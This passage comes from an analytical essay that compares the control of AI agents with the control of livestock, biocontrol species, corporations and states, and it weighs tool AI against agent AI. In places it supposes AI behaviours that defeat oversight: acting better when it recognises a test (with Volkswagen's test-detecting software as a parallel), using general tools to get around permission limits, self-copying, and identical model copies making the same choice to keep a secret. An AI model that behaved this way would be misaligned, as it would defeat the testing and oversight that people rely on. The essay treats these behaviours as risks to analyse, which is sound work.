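Besides relying on temperament, farmers decide which animals mate, castrate most of the males they don't want to breed from, and keep the herd behind fences. They also kill dangerous animals. Killing an aggressive young bull removes the danger and keeps its genes out of the next generation.

This control can extend to whole populations. In 2001 British officials ordered the slaughter of more than six million farm animals to end an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Individual animals may have struggled, but they could not have found out about the policy or organised against it.

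Domesticated animals still kill people. In the United States, dogs kill around 40 people a year by biting them or knocking them over, and cattle kill around 20. Dogs do the most harm by spreading rabies, which kills an estimated 59,000 people a year worldwide, nearly all of whom caught it from dogs. Most of those deaths happen in poorer countries in Asia and Africa, where people have the least control over dogs. Many dogs there roam freely, and few are vaccinated.

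Livestock can also escape and breed. The United States has roughly six million feral pigs, many of them descended from farm animals, and they dig up crops across much of the South. Hunters and trappers kill many of them every year but have not eliminated them. The pigs have the same drives as their relatives on farms, but nobody controls their breeding or fences them in.

### The bees that escaped in Brazil

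Honeybees show how quickly people can lose control of an animal they breed. European honeybees did poorly in the Brazilian tropics, so in 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought queens from Africa, hoping to breed a bee that suited the climate and was still gentle enough to keep. African bees defend their nests much more fiercely than European bees, and far more of them sting at once.

Kerr kept the colonies at an apiary near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo. The hive entrances had grids with gaps wide enough for a worker but too narrow for a queen. A colony can't settle elsewhere without its queen, so the grids kept the colonies at the apiary. In 1957 a beekeeper removed the grids, apparently because they were scraping pollen off the workers' legs, and 26 swarms left with their queens.

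The African bees bred with the local European ones, and their descendants spread up to several hundred kilometres a year. They reached Texas in 1990. They have killed perhaps a thousand people, though nobody has kept a reliable count. Brazilian beekeepers eventually moved their hives away from houses, wore heavier clothing and bred from gentler colonies. Many came to prefer the new bees, which produce plenty of honey.

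Kerr had a sensible plan to breed out the aggression, but it needed several generations, and the bees escaped before he could carry it out. The grids on the hives served as an interlock. An engineer can replace a boiler's missing safety valve before the next firing, but putting the grids back would not have recovered the queens.

### Releasing one species against another

The bees escaped by accident, but people have also released thousands of species on purpose. Classical biological control means bringing in a pest's natural enemy from abroad, usually from the pest's native region, and letting it establish a permanent population. The enemy can be a predator, a parasite, a pathogen or, if the pest is a weed, an insect that eats it. In the 1920s, when prickly pear cactus had overrun more than 20 million hectares of Australia, the government released an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*,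 whose caterpillars eat the cactus from inside. Within about ten years, the caterpillars had destroyed most of it.

Few releases work as well as this. The BIOCAT database, which the research organisation CABI maintains, lists 6,158 introductions of 2,384 insect species against insect pests in 148 countries up to 2010. About a third of the introductions led to a lasting population, and a tenth brought the pest under satisfactory control. The plant-health body EPPO reports 1,555 releases of 468 species against weeds in 90 countries up to 2012.

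Two reviews of the weed programmes give very different figures for the share of releases that did harm, because they define harm differently. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) counts every species seen attacking a native or useful plant in the field, even for a few days. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) grades each case from minimal to massive, and calls the harm significant only if it affected a whole plant population.

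| What counts as harm | Species that did it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded attack on a native or useful plant (Hinz and colleagues) | 60 of 457 | 13.1% |
| Sustained attack, which can continue without the target weed (Hinz and colleagues) | 18 of 457 | 3.9% |
| Damage to a plant population (Suckling and Sforza) | 4 of 512 | 0.8% |
| Sustained attack with the potential to damage a plant population (Hinz and colleagues) | 2 of 457 | 0.4% |

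The last two rows differ partly because Suckling and Sforza include the cactus moth, while Hinz and colleagues treat it as a separate case. Governments released the moth on Caribbean islands in 1957, and it later reached Florida, either by flying or on imported plants. It now threatens native cacti there, including one of the rarest plants in North America. Suckling and Sforza rate its harm to native cacti as the only massive harm in their review.

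All these figures are minimums, because few people checked for harm afterwards. In *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, van Lenteren and Bueno (2026) reviewed 1,099 natural enemies tested or used in Latin America and the Caribbean. Among the introduced insects and other invertebrates, they found one with documented harm, the harlequin ladybird, which eats many other insects besides aphids. Four countries reported fewer native ladybirds after it arrived. But hardly anyone monitored releases for side effects until about 50 years ago, and van Lenteren and Bueno expect that small declines often went unnoticed.

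Suckling and Sforza think somebody would probably have noticed if a plant population had declined. This seems reasonable for conspicuous plants such as thistles and cacti, but less so for insects, because few people count them. The 0.8% figure is therefore better evidence about weed programmes than about biological control in general.

### Toads, mongooses and snails

The worst cases involve predators that eat almost anything they can catch. Planters brought the small Indian mongoose to Jamaica in 1872 to kill rats in the sugar cane. It killed rats, but it also ate reptiles, amphibians and ground-nesting birds, damaged crops and carried rabies.

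In 1935 officials in Queensland released cane toads to protect sugar cane from beetles. The toads had little effect on the beetles, which spend much of their lives underground or high on the cane. The toads also spread across northern Australia, where they poison the lizards, snakes and marsupials that try to eat them.

The rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the south-eastern United States, was introduced to Hawaii and French Polynesia to eat the giant African snail, another introduced species, but it also ate native snails. It arrived on Moorea in 1977, and within about ten years all seven of the island's native species of *Partula* tree snail were extinct in the wild.

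Some fairly specialised insects released against weeds have damaged native plants closely related to their targets, which complicates the idea that specialists are safe and generalists dangerous. *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a weevil that people released in North America in the 1960s against European thistles, feeds on thistles and their close relatives, and it has damaged native thistles. The cactus moth, which eats mainly cacti, did well in Australia because there are no native cacti there, but the same diet made it a threat to the native cacti of Florida.

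In *Indirect nontarget effects of host-specific biological control agents*, Pearson and Callaway argue that even a complete specialist, an insect that attacks only its target, can harm other species through the food web. In one suspected case, gall flies released against knapweed, a rangeland weed, became abundant without removing much of it, and deer mice ate the flies' larvae and multiplied. Some generalists, by contrast, eat so many species that no single one suffers much. The Chinese mantis, which reached North America by accident, eats a wide variety of insects but seems to have only weak effects on each.

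The pattern holds only roughly. Generalist predators caused the worst extinctions, mostly on islands whose animals had never encountered similar predators. Specialists were usually safe if the place of release had no valued species related to the target. Regulators now approve very few generalists, so the good recent record is weak evidence of how safe generalists would be.

The claim that nobody can recall a release is more accurate, but it also has exceptions. About two thirds of the introductions in the BIOCAT figures have no record of lasting establishment, so many released populations probably died out on their own. In 1979 people released about 30 mongooses on the Japanese island of Amami Oshima to hunt venomous snakes, but the mongooses ate rare rabbits instead. The Japanese government declared the island free of mongooses in 2024, after trapping them for more than two decades. Cane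 toads live across a far larger area, and nobody has a realistic way to remove them all.

### Testing before release

Researchers now try to find out what a species will attack before they release it. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* describes how they collect a pest's natural enemies in its home region and test them in a quarantine laboratory to see which other species each enemy will attack, and which it prefers. For an insect that eats weeds, they usually test the target weed's closest relatives first and then more distant ones, because related plants tend to share the features that attract an insect.

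The tests used to cover much less. Until about 1960, researchers either did no testing or checked only that the insect would leave crops alone. From the 1960s they tested more relatives of the weed, but usually ones from the insect's home region. They did not regularly include plants native to the place of release until about 1990. Before releasing the thistle weevil, they tested only one native North American thistle of the genus it later damaged, and checked only whether adult weevils fed on it.

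The share of biological control releases that led to an attack on a plant other than the target fell from 14.8% before 1961 to 5.3% between 1991 and 2008. Hinz and colleagues think that better tests, stricter rules or both explain the fall. Some of the fall could also be because more recent releases have had less time to lead to such attacks. Hinz and colleagues ended their count in 2008 to reduce this problem.

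In the United States, testing and permits take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Worldcrunch. One researcher who favours careful permitting described it to Undark (2025) as "a long, convoluted, crazy process".

Hinz and colleagues compared 132 cases of recorded attacks with what researchers knew before the release. Researchers had predicted 70 of them, or could have done so from that knowledge, though they underestimated the extent of 21 of these. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant. In the remaining four, tests had indicated that the plant would be safe, but none of those attacks did significant harm.

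Two of the four cases are particularly relevant to AI. A beetle released to control the weed parthenium started eating sunflowers because pollen from the weed had landed on them and stimulated it to feed. The sunflowers used in tests before its release had none of this pollen. In the other case, researchers in New Zealand tested a moth from one population and then released a mixture of two populations with different diets. An AI agent might likewise pass its tests and then misbehave because of something it reads on a website, or because the company deploys a later version than the one it tested.

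### How far AI agents resemble animals

The tests work on insects partly because they usually overstate the danger. In a cage, an insect may eat a plant that it would ignore in a field, where it could look for something better. Suckling and Sforza mention comparisons of later laboratory tests with field observations, which suggest that people might never have introduced some successful and harmless species if they had relied on such tests. AI tests may err in the opposite direction, because a model, unlike an insect, may behave better when it recognises a test.

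Researchers also know roughly which species to test an insect on, since it is most likely to attack relatives of its target. Developers have no comparable guide to the situations in which an AI agent might go wrong. The same agent may book travel and edit a company's database, which makes it more like a generalist predator such as the mongoose than a specialist such as the moth. AI companies also release new models several times a year, so most models would be replaced before three years of testing were complete.

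People are much more capable than the animals they keep, which gives critics a good reply to the whole record of domestication. A dog that steals food when its owner leaves the room is pursuing a goal and evading supervision, but it can't copy the key to the larder or persuade the neighbours to help. Humans gained power over other species largely through greater capability, so critics can say they fear that more capable AI would put people in the dog's position.

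Today's AI agents are worse than people at some tasks and better at others, such as writing code quickly and recalling technical documents. Farm animals are therefore a fair comparison only for tasks at which the agent is clearly weaker than its supervisor. If the agent is stronger, the supervisor may not recognise ways the agent could get around its restrictions.

This limits how much domestication should change the estimate of the risk. In the calculation with invented numbers, the chance that causes which AI shares explain the safety of past technologies stood at about 0.51 after the evidence about controllers. Domesticated animals have mostly stayed under control. The shared causes would have led people to expect this with a probability of 0.9. Someone who credits goallessness for the safety of machines might still have given it 0.8, because the keepers are so much more capable. The chance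 then becomes

(0.51 × 0.9) / (0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

and the risk falls from 10.2% to about 9.7%. Someone who thinks the capability gap explains almost everything would make no change at all.

The failures of biological control don't clearly support the goallessness objection either. Kudzu, a vine that American farmers planted in the 1930s to stop soil erosion, has no goals in the demanding sense, yet it has spread over much of the South. Cane toads and kudzu became uncontrollable because they reproduce without anyone's help. If reproduction is the main danger, critics should worry less about whether an AI agent has goals and more about whether it can make copies of itself and find computers to run them on.

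Most AI agents don't copy themselves, but people often copy the models that agents run on. If a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model from every customer within hours, much as a farmer can bring in a herd. If it publishes the model's file, anyone can download it, and the company can't delete their copies. Publishing is closer to releasing an insect, though a copied file reaches another continent in minutes, while the African bees took 33 years to get from Brazil to Texas.

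## Corporations, bureaucracies and markets

Corporations are the strongest precedent for expecting people to stay in control of AI agents. For centuries they have pursued goals and studied the officials who regulate them, without ending humanity. People control cattle partly by being cleverer than them, but they have no such advantage over a large corporation, which can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone.

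### When a group is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call something an agent if it has a picture of how things are and motivations about how they should be, and can act on that picture to satisfy those motivations. A company can meet this definition. Its accounts and reports describe its situation, its board sets targets, and its staff try something else when a plan fails.

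List and Pettit argue that a company's views are not simply its members' views added together, because adding views together can produce contradictions. Suppose three directors agree to withdraw a product only if it is harmful and nobody can fix it.

| | Is it harmful? | Is it impossible to fix? | Should we withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
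| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority votes commit the board to selling a product it considers harmful and impossible to fix. To be consistent, the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question. If it sticks to its answers about harm and repair, it will withdraw a product that two of its three directors wanted to keep. Its decision is more than a count of its members' opinions, and List and Pettit think this is a good reason to treat such groups as agents in their own right.

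A bureaucracy can qualify too. A tax office has records, a revenue target and procedures for pursuing people who don't pay. A market is a doubtful case. The price of wheat reflects a lot of information about harvests and demand, and the market has feedback, since a high price attracts more sellers. But it has no single goal, because buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and nobody sets a target for the market as a whole.

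The statistician Cosma Shalizi avoids attributing goals to bureaucracies either. In a passage that the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies both have an "implacable drive" to expand, choosing "drive" because he found "purpose" too anthropomorphic.

More important for control, firms adapt to the people who might stop them. A firm hires lawyers to find gaps in a new rule and lobbyists to prevent the next one. Firms therefore have goals in the demanding sense, unlike thermostats and the Morris worm.

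### The argument that proves too much

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, the researcher who founded the project, used corporations to test the standard case for AI catastrophe. That case has three steps. First, people will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for people, because good goals are hard to specify or instil. Third, such systems would be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

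Grace then rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A company that tries only to maximise revenue may be useful until it is powerful enough to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Large companies can also do things no individual could, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, corporations should lead to catastrophe. Grace accepts that the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but few people think those problems will end the world.

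If an argument leads to a false conclusion when applied to corporations, it must have a false premise or a missing one. Grace expects some people to reply that corporations are made up of people, or aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She says any of these may be true, but then the argument about AI has to include it and show that AI is different. A few parts of the argument, such as the claims about machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think those parts are essential.

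She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later summary of the debate, still lists the corporate comparison among the points that need an explanation.

### How much cleverer a group can be

One explanation is that corporations are superhuman only at some tasks. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* contrasts aircraft design, which a firm can divide among thousands of engineers, with the board game Go. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go than to pick its best player. Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their chess moves over the internet. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

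Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, offers a simple model of how a group's best idea improves with its size in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*. Each person suggests one idea, and the group keeps the best. The quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the best of 100 ideas scores about 150 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 165. (Miles gives about 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10.) Each tenfold increase in staff helps less than the one before, and even if everyone on Earth contributed, the best idea would score only about 230.

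The model makes companies look more capable than they are, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best one. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that a commentator thought was a mistake but that turned out to be crucial to winning. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000, and had learned the move by playing against itself. A company playing Go would probably have rejected the move if an employee had suggested it.

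Companies are also slow. Miles distinguishes how much work a system gets through from how quickly it responds. Posting a hard disk moves a great deal of data, but the first byte takes days to arrive. A company can likewise do the work of thousands of people, but it can't react faster than the people who make its decisions. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories and says companies come closest to "collective" superintelligence, rather than the kinds based on faster or better thinking.

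These are good replies to the claim that AI can be no more dangerous than a corporation. But anyone who uses them concedes much of what Grace asked for, because the danger then depends on AI being much faster, more coherent or better at strategy than any human organisation. Arbital's comparison is with a hypothetical AI that can redesign its own thinking and coordinates perfectly with its copies. Today's AI agents are faster than a company at many tasks, but nobody has shown that they are better at long-term strategy. The replies also weaken the goallessness objection, because they attribute the danger to goals combined with these other abilities rather than to goals alone.

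### States as artificial agents

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short response to Grace, argues that corporations are too weak an example. The most powerful AI systems are the most worrying, so they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and caused disasters. Companies may look safe partly because governments would never let them own nuclear weapons. The response leaves open whether governments' record supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

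In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) puts states and corporations in the same class as AI. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection. Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than their members, so he wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. In Runciman's reading, such a state is an artificial agent because it can act on a scale no person can, although it is no more intelligent than the people in it.

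Modern states and corporations are also easy to replicate. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, but a similar kind of state has made both prosperous. Runciman calls the resulting growth in wealth and life expectancy "the First Singularity", after futurists' term for a coming transformation by AI. He doesn't regard the First Singularity as safe. If people destroy the world by war or by exhausting its resources, he writes, states and corporations will have done it. He also notes that states and corporations have never become entirely independent of the people who make them up, and worries that AI could change this.

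Reviewing Runciman's book in the *Literary Review*, Blake Smith draws the hopeful lesson that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI. Oliver Eagleton was much more critical in the *New Statesman* (2023), complaining that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and writes as if an undifferentiated "we" had willingly handed over control. Eagleton asks whether that "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who cites humanity's survival as proof of control, because the people worst affected often had no control to hand over.

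### Large models as a social technology

Runciman compares AI with institutions because he thinks both can be agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make a similar comparison, but because they think it is a mistake to see large models mainly as agents. In their view, a large language model condenses text much as a market price compresses many facts about production into one number, or as government statistics summarize a population. A person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

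If Farrell and colleagues are right, the critics are wrong to say that large models have goals, but people who cite electricity are also using the wrong reference class. Farrell and colleagues say that social technologies have had very different effects from steam and electricity. They expect models to raise the same problems as print, markets and bureaucracies, such as misinformation and shifts in who holds power. For instance, when central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables, they paid little attention to the instability building in the housing market before the 2008 crisis.

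People learned to limit the damage from earlier social technologies, with libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. But Farrell and colleagues stress that these protections took long, deliberate effort, worked unevenly and needed constant revision. This record partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions, but it doesn't support the idea that a new technology becomes safe by default.

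In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is plausible for a model that only continues text, but less convincing for an AI agent. A company's filing system has no goals, but the company that uses it does. Likewise, a language model could be a summary of human writing and also part of something that pursues a goal.

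Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks such as making a program pass its tests, so some of what a model does is not a summary of what people wrote. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were far from having them.

### The East India Company in Bengal

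The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600. In 1765, after its army had defeated the local rulers, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where perhaps 30 million people lived. The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. The traditional estimate is that 10 million people died, though some historians think the number was much lower.

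The Company kept collecting taxes through the famine, although it had not caused the drought. Warren Hastings, its governor in Bengal, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, but that net collections in 1771 were still higher than in 1768. He explained that revenue had not fallen with the population because it was "violently kept up to its former standard".

The Company's directors in London had limited control over their employees, many of whom made fortunes by trading on their own account. A letter took about six months to reach Bengal, so an order could arrive a year after the events that prompted it. Parliament had the legal power to intervene, but many of its members owned Company shares. In 1773, when the Company was nearly bankrupt and needed a loan of £1.4 million, Parliament passed its first law to regulate the Company's government of India. By the early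 nineteenth century the Company had an army of around 200,000 men. The British government took over its territories only in 1858, after a large rebellion, and the Company dissolved in 1874.

Humanity survived the East India Company, but the people of Bengal had no control over it. The state used its power to dissolve the corporation nearly 90 years too late for them, and doing so only replaced one foreign ruler with another.

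### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Modern firms face far stricter laws, but they can still hide harm for years. In 2006 engineers at Volkswagen realised that a new diesel engine could not meet both the company's other requirements and American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. They wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the car's pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road.

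According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, some engineers objected in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. The company put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States. One study estimated that the extra pollution caused about 60 early deaths there by 2015.

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in 2014 by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. One car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee ignored his instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently when tested. The company paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in the United States and is still one of the world's largest carmakers.

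A boiler could not have cheated an inspection in this way. Regulators found out because somebody tested the cars in a way the software did not recognise and a person inside the company disclosed the cheating. Both are useful precedents for testing AI agents, but the cars had been on sale for about seven years by then.

### Why corporations have not been worse

Employees can refuse an order, leak it or resign. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A corporate plan to kill everybody would meet resistance at every level, because it would also kill the employees and their families. This is probably the best explanation of why no company has tried. Employees are a much weaker safeguard against ordinary harm, which falls mostly on strangers. Volkswagen's engineers objected but then obeyed, and many of the East India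 Company's employees went to Bengal to get rich.

A firm staffed by AI agents would lose much of this protection. Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, so an agent might decline to help with a fraud. But human employees differ from one another, and a plan that needs many of them can fail because of one. Suppose 50 employees know a secret and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

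1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the 50 are copies of one AI model with the same information, they may all make the same choice, and the chance could be close to 2%. A manager could also delete an agent that objected and start another. But investigators could read an agent's logs, if the firm had kept them, and run a copy of the agent to see what it would do, which they can't do with a human employee.

The slowness of companies would protect people even less. A decision that now waits two weeks for a committee might take AI agents a few minutes, while regulators would still need months unless they used AI too. Construction, shipping and court cases would still take time, so a firm that makes physical things would speed up less than one that trades shares.

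Competition would survive automation better. Arbital emphasises that every company deals with equally large rivals, larger alliances, governments and trading partners, all of whom think about as fast as it does. This balance could last if many firms used AI agents of similar ability, but it would fail if one firm's agents were far ahead or if most firms relied on the same flawed model. Competition also limits a company's power without necessarily limiting the harm it does. Volkswagen cheated to sell more diesel cars in America, and a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes an extreme case, an economy of automated corporations, though he admitted that he had probably gone too far. Researchers who write about "gradual disempowerment" fear a slower version, in which people lose influence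 as institutions stop needing them.

States can fine companies, break them up or dissolve them, and can prosecute their managers personally. According to Arbital, personal liability is important because an executive who fears prison may refuse to do what would profit the company. An AI agent has no such fear unless its training happens to produce something similar, so if AI agents ran a firm, the law would have to act on its owners. A court could still freeze the firm's bank accounts, as long as the firm depended on banks and on its legal status. But dissolving the firm would not delete copies of its agents held elsewhere. States have no such authority above them, which makes control a less plausible explanation for their record than it is for companies, and deterrence and luck more plausible ones.

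### Two ways to count the record

How much corporations should change the estimate of the risk depends on what counts as staying under control. In the calculation with invented numbers, the chance that causes which AI shares explain the safety of past technologies stood at 0.54 after the evidence about animals. Suppose corporations count as a success because none has taken control of civilisation. The shared causes would have led people to expect this with a probability of 0.9. Someone who credits goallessness for the safety of machines might have given it 0.75, because corporations have people inside them. The chance then becomes

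(0.54 × 0.9) / (0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58

and the risk falls from 9.7% to about 8.9%.

Someone who counts the East India Company's rule as a loss of control on the scale of a civilisation would use the opposite probabilities, 0.1 and 0.25. The chance would then fall to about 0.32 and the risk rise to about 13.9%. Not counting it fits the definition better, since the British state did eventually stop the Company. But that takes Parliament's point of view, and a Bengali farmer in 1770 would have had good reason to count it.

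## Whether agency is a choice made at deployment

The first reply to the claim that advanced AI has goals and acts alone is that a model becomes an agent only when somebody makes it one, and they can decide how independently it acts. Unlike a company, which has to pursue some goal to do anything, a language model can be very useful while only answering questions.

### How a model becomes an agent

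Suppose a small firm wants to use AI to pay its suppliers. At first the bookkeeper pastes an invoice into a chat window and reads in the model's output that the firm owes £180 by Friday. The bookkeeper still has to make the payment. The firm then turns the model into an agent by putting software around it.

The software gives the model a list of tools, such as "look up supplier" and "make payment", and carries out the commands the model returns. A command that isn't on the list has no effect, so the firm can replace "make payment" with "draft payment", which puts a completed form on the bookkeeper's screen.

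The software runs the model in a loop, so that one command can follow another. The firm can limit the number of rounds or make the loop wait for the bookkeeper before certain commands.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to send it any earlier information it needs. An agent's memory is often just a file of notes that the agent writes and the software sends back in later calls. If the agent notes a supplier's new bank details, for example, it can use them next month. The firm can read the notes, delete them or run the agent without them.

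Finally, the tools need permissions, such as passwords and keys, to work on real accounts. The firm might give the agent a key that only lets it see the balance, or one that lets it pay existing suppliers up to £200.

Some tools let an agent get around these restrictions. If an agent can run any program and use the internet, it can write a program to send an email even though its operator left email off the list. Many coding agents have such a tool.

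In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of how regulators define agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) conclude that agency comes from the software around a model, not from how advanced the model is. In their view, a huge model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. The UK's data-protection regulator worries that an agent's purposes may be too broad. Osmond and Jego answer that if an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, that is because a developer failed to restrict its access.

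Narayanan and Kapoor conclude more broadly that the risks lie in deployment rather than development. They qualify this with "primarily" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but not in their later guide. If they are right, "advanced AI acts alone" describes how some people might set AI up, and others can set it up differently. In the essay, they borrow several ways of doing so from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and having it refer risky decisions to a person. In the guide, they say that controlling AI this way doesn't seem particularly hard and doesn't depend on alignment, or getting the AI itself to act as people intend.

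### Tools, agents and services

This argument is older than today's AI agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver into accepting it would serve.

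In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then explains that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so leave the execution out. He expected even very advanced AI to be tools by default.

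He was largely right that the two steps can be separated, since the software around a language model carries out the commands. His expectation about the default was much less accurate, because the leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents.

A tool may also give people less control than it seems to. One commenter on the post joked that a tool asked for peace on earth might display "press Enter for achieving peace". Someone who can't understand a plan gains little control by starting it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool has to find the best use of its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act.

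In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. Agents are worth more because people want results more than advice. Gwern thinks they will also be more intelligent, because learning involves choosing what to study, how long to compute and when to look something up. An agent can also always limit itself to giving answers, so with enough training it should at least match any tool, and do better wherever acting helps.

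However, much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computer, such as a network focusing on one part of a picture, which has no direct effect on the outside world. His argument about intelligence supports letting AI run searches and experiments, but it gives little reason to let AI make payments.

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) defended something closer to Karnofsky's view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected general AI to arrive as a collection of services, each performing a limited task such as translation, and one of them would develop new services. Agents would be one product among many. A system that has to finish a limited task in a limited time has little use for extra resources or for protecting itself afterwards, however intelligent it is. Most of the tasks today's agents perform do come to an end, as in Drexler's account, but one general model does work that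 he would have divided among many specialised systems.

By 2025 some researchers thought that non-agentic AI would have to be designed on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which UNU's *Beyond AGI* describes as being for "understanding rather than acting". One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use the theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system could also estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the chance was too high.

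Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is one of the founders of modern deep learning. Like Karnofsky, he and his co-authors think people can choose to have AI that doesn't act. But they trace the dangers of agents to how companies now train AI, so they think the choice is made during development. Even then it would not be final, because a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some goal and have a simple program carry out each answer.

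### Competition between firms

If agents that act alone are more profitable, a firm that restricts its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Gwern explains the pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up the rest can never make the whole process more than

1 / h

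times as fast. If a person's checks take up half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program will only double the speed.

Suppose that an agent's task has 100 steps, and that a person needs 20 seconds to approve a step.

| Oversight | Time if the AI takes 5 seconds per step | Time if the AI takes half a second per step |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step | 41 min 40 s | 34 min 10 s |
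| A person approves two steps | 9 min | 1 min 30 s |
| No approvals | 8 min 20 s | 50 s |

Approving every step makes the task take five times as long with the slower AI and 41 times as long with the faster one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and expect that a person who has to approve everything will either start approving steps without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They favour checking less often, as in the middle row, which adds only 40 seconds.

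So competition is a strong argument against constant approval but a weaker one against oversight in general. The middle row still requires somebody to know in advance which two steps are dangerous, and as the AI gets faster, even 40 seconds becomes a large part of the total time. People may also make the results worse. In chess matches between teams of people and computers, according to Gwern, people at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

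Drexler thinks this pressure is much weaker for important decisions. A trader or an army may hand tactical control to AI because reaction time matters. In strategic decisions the stakes are higher and speed matters less, so people have time to evaluate advice. This is plausible for one large decision, such as whether to buy a rival. But an agent that sets prices, orders stock and answers complaints every hour may determine much of a shop's strategy without anyone deciding what that strategy should be.

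Governments can also change what competition rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They think safety contributed to this, partly because regulators could take away a company's licence. They accept that competition did not reward safety in social media, because it is hard to prove which product caused a harm and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to be more like social media.

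*AGI isn't just a technology* argues that it is implausible that everyone will stop short of fully agentic AI. That seems right, but most firms could still restrict most of their agents. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat competitive deployment and AI that pursues the wrong goals as separate routes to catastrophe. The distinction is useful here because a firm under competitive pressure may hand over too much control to an agent that does exactly what the firm asked.

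### Habits learned in training

An operator can remove an agent's tools but receives the model as its developer trained it. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't produce docile tools just by wanting them, because AI tends to become more driven as training makes it more effective.

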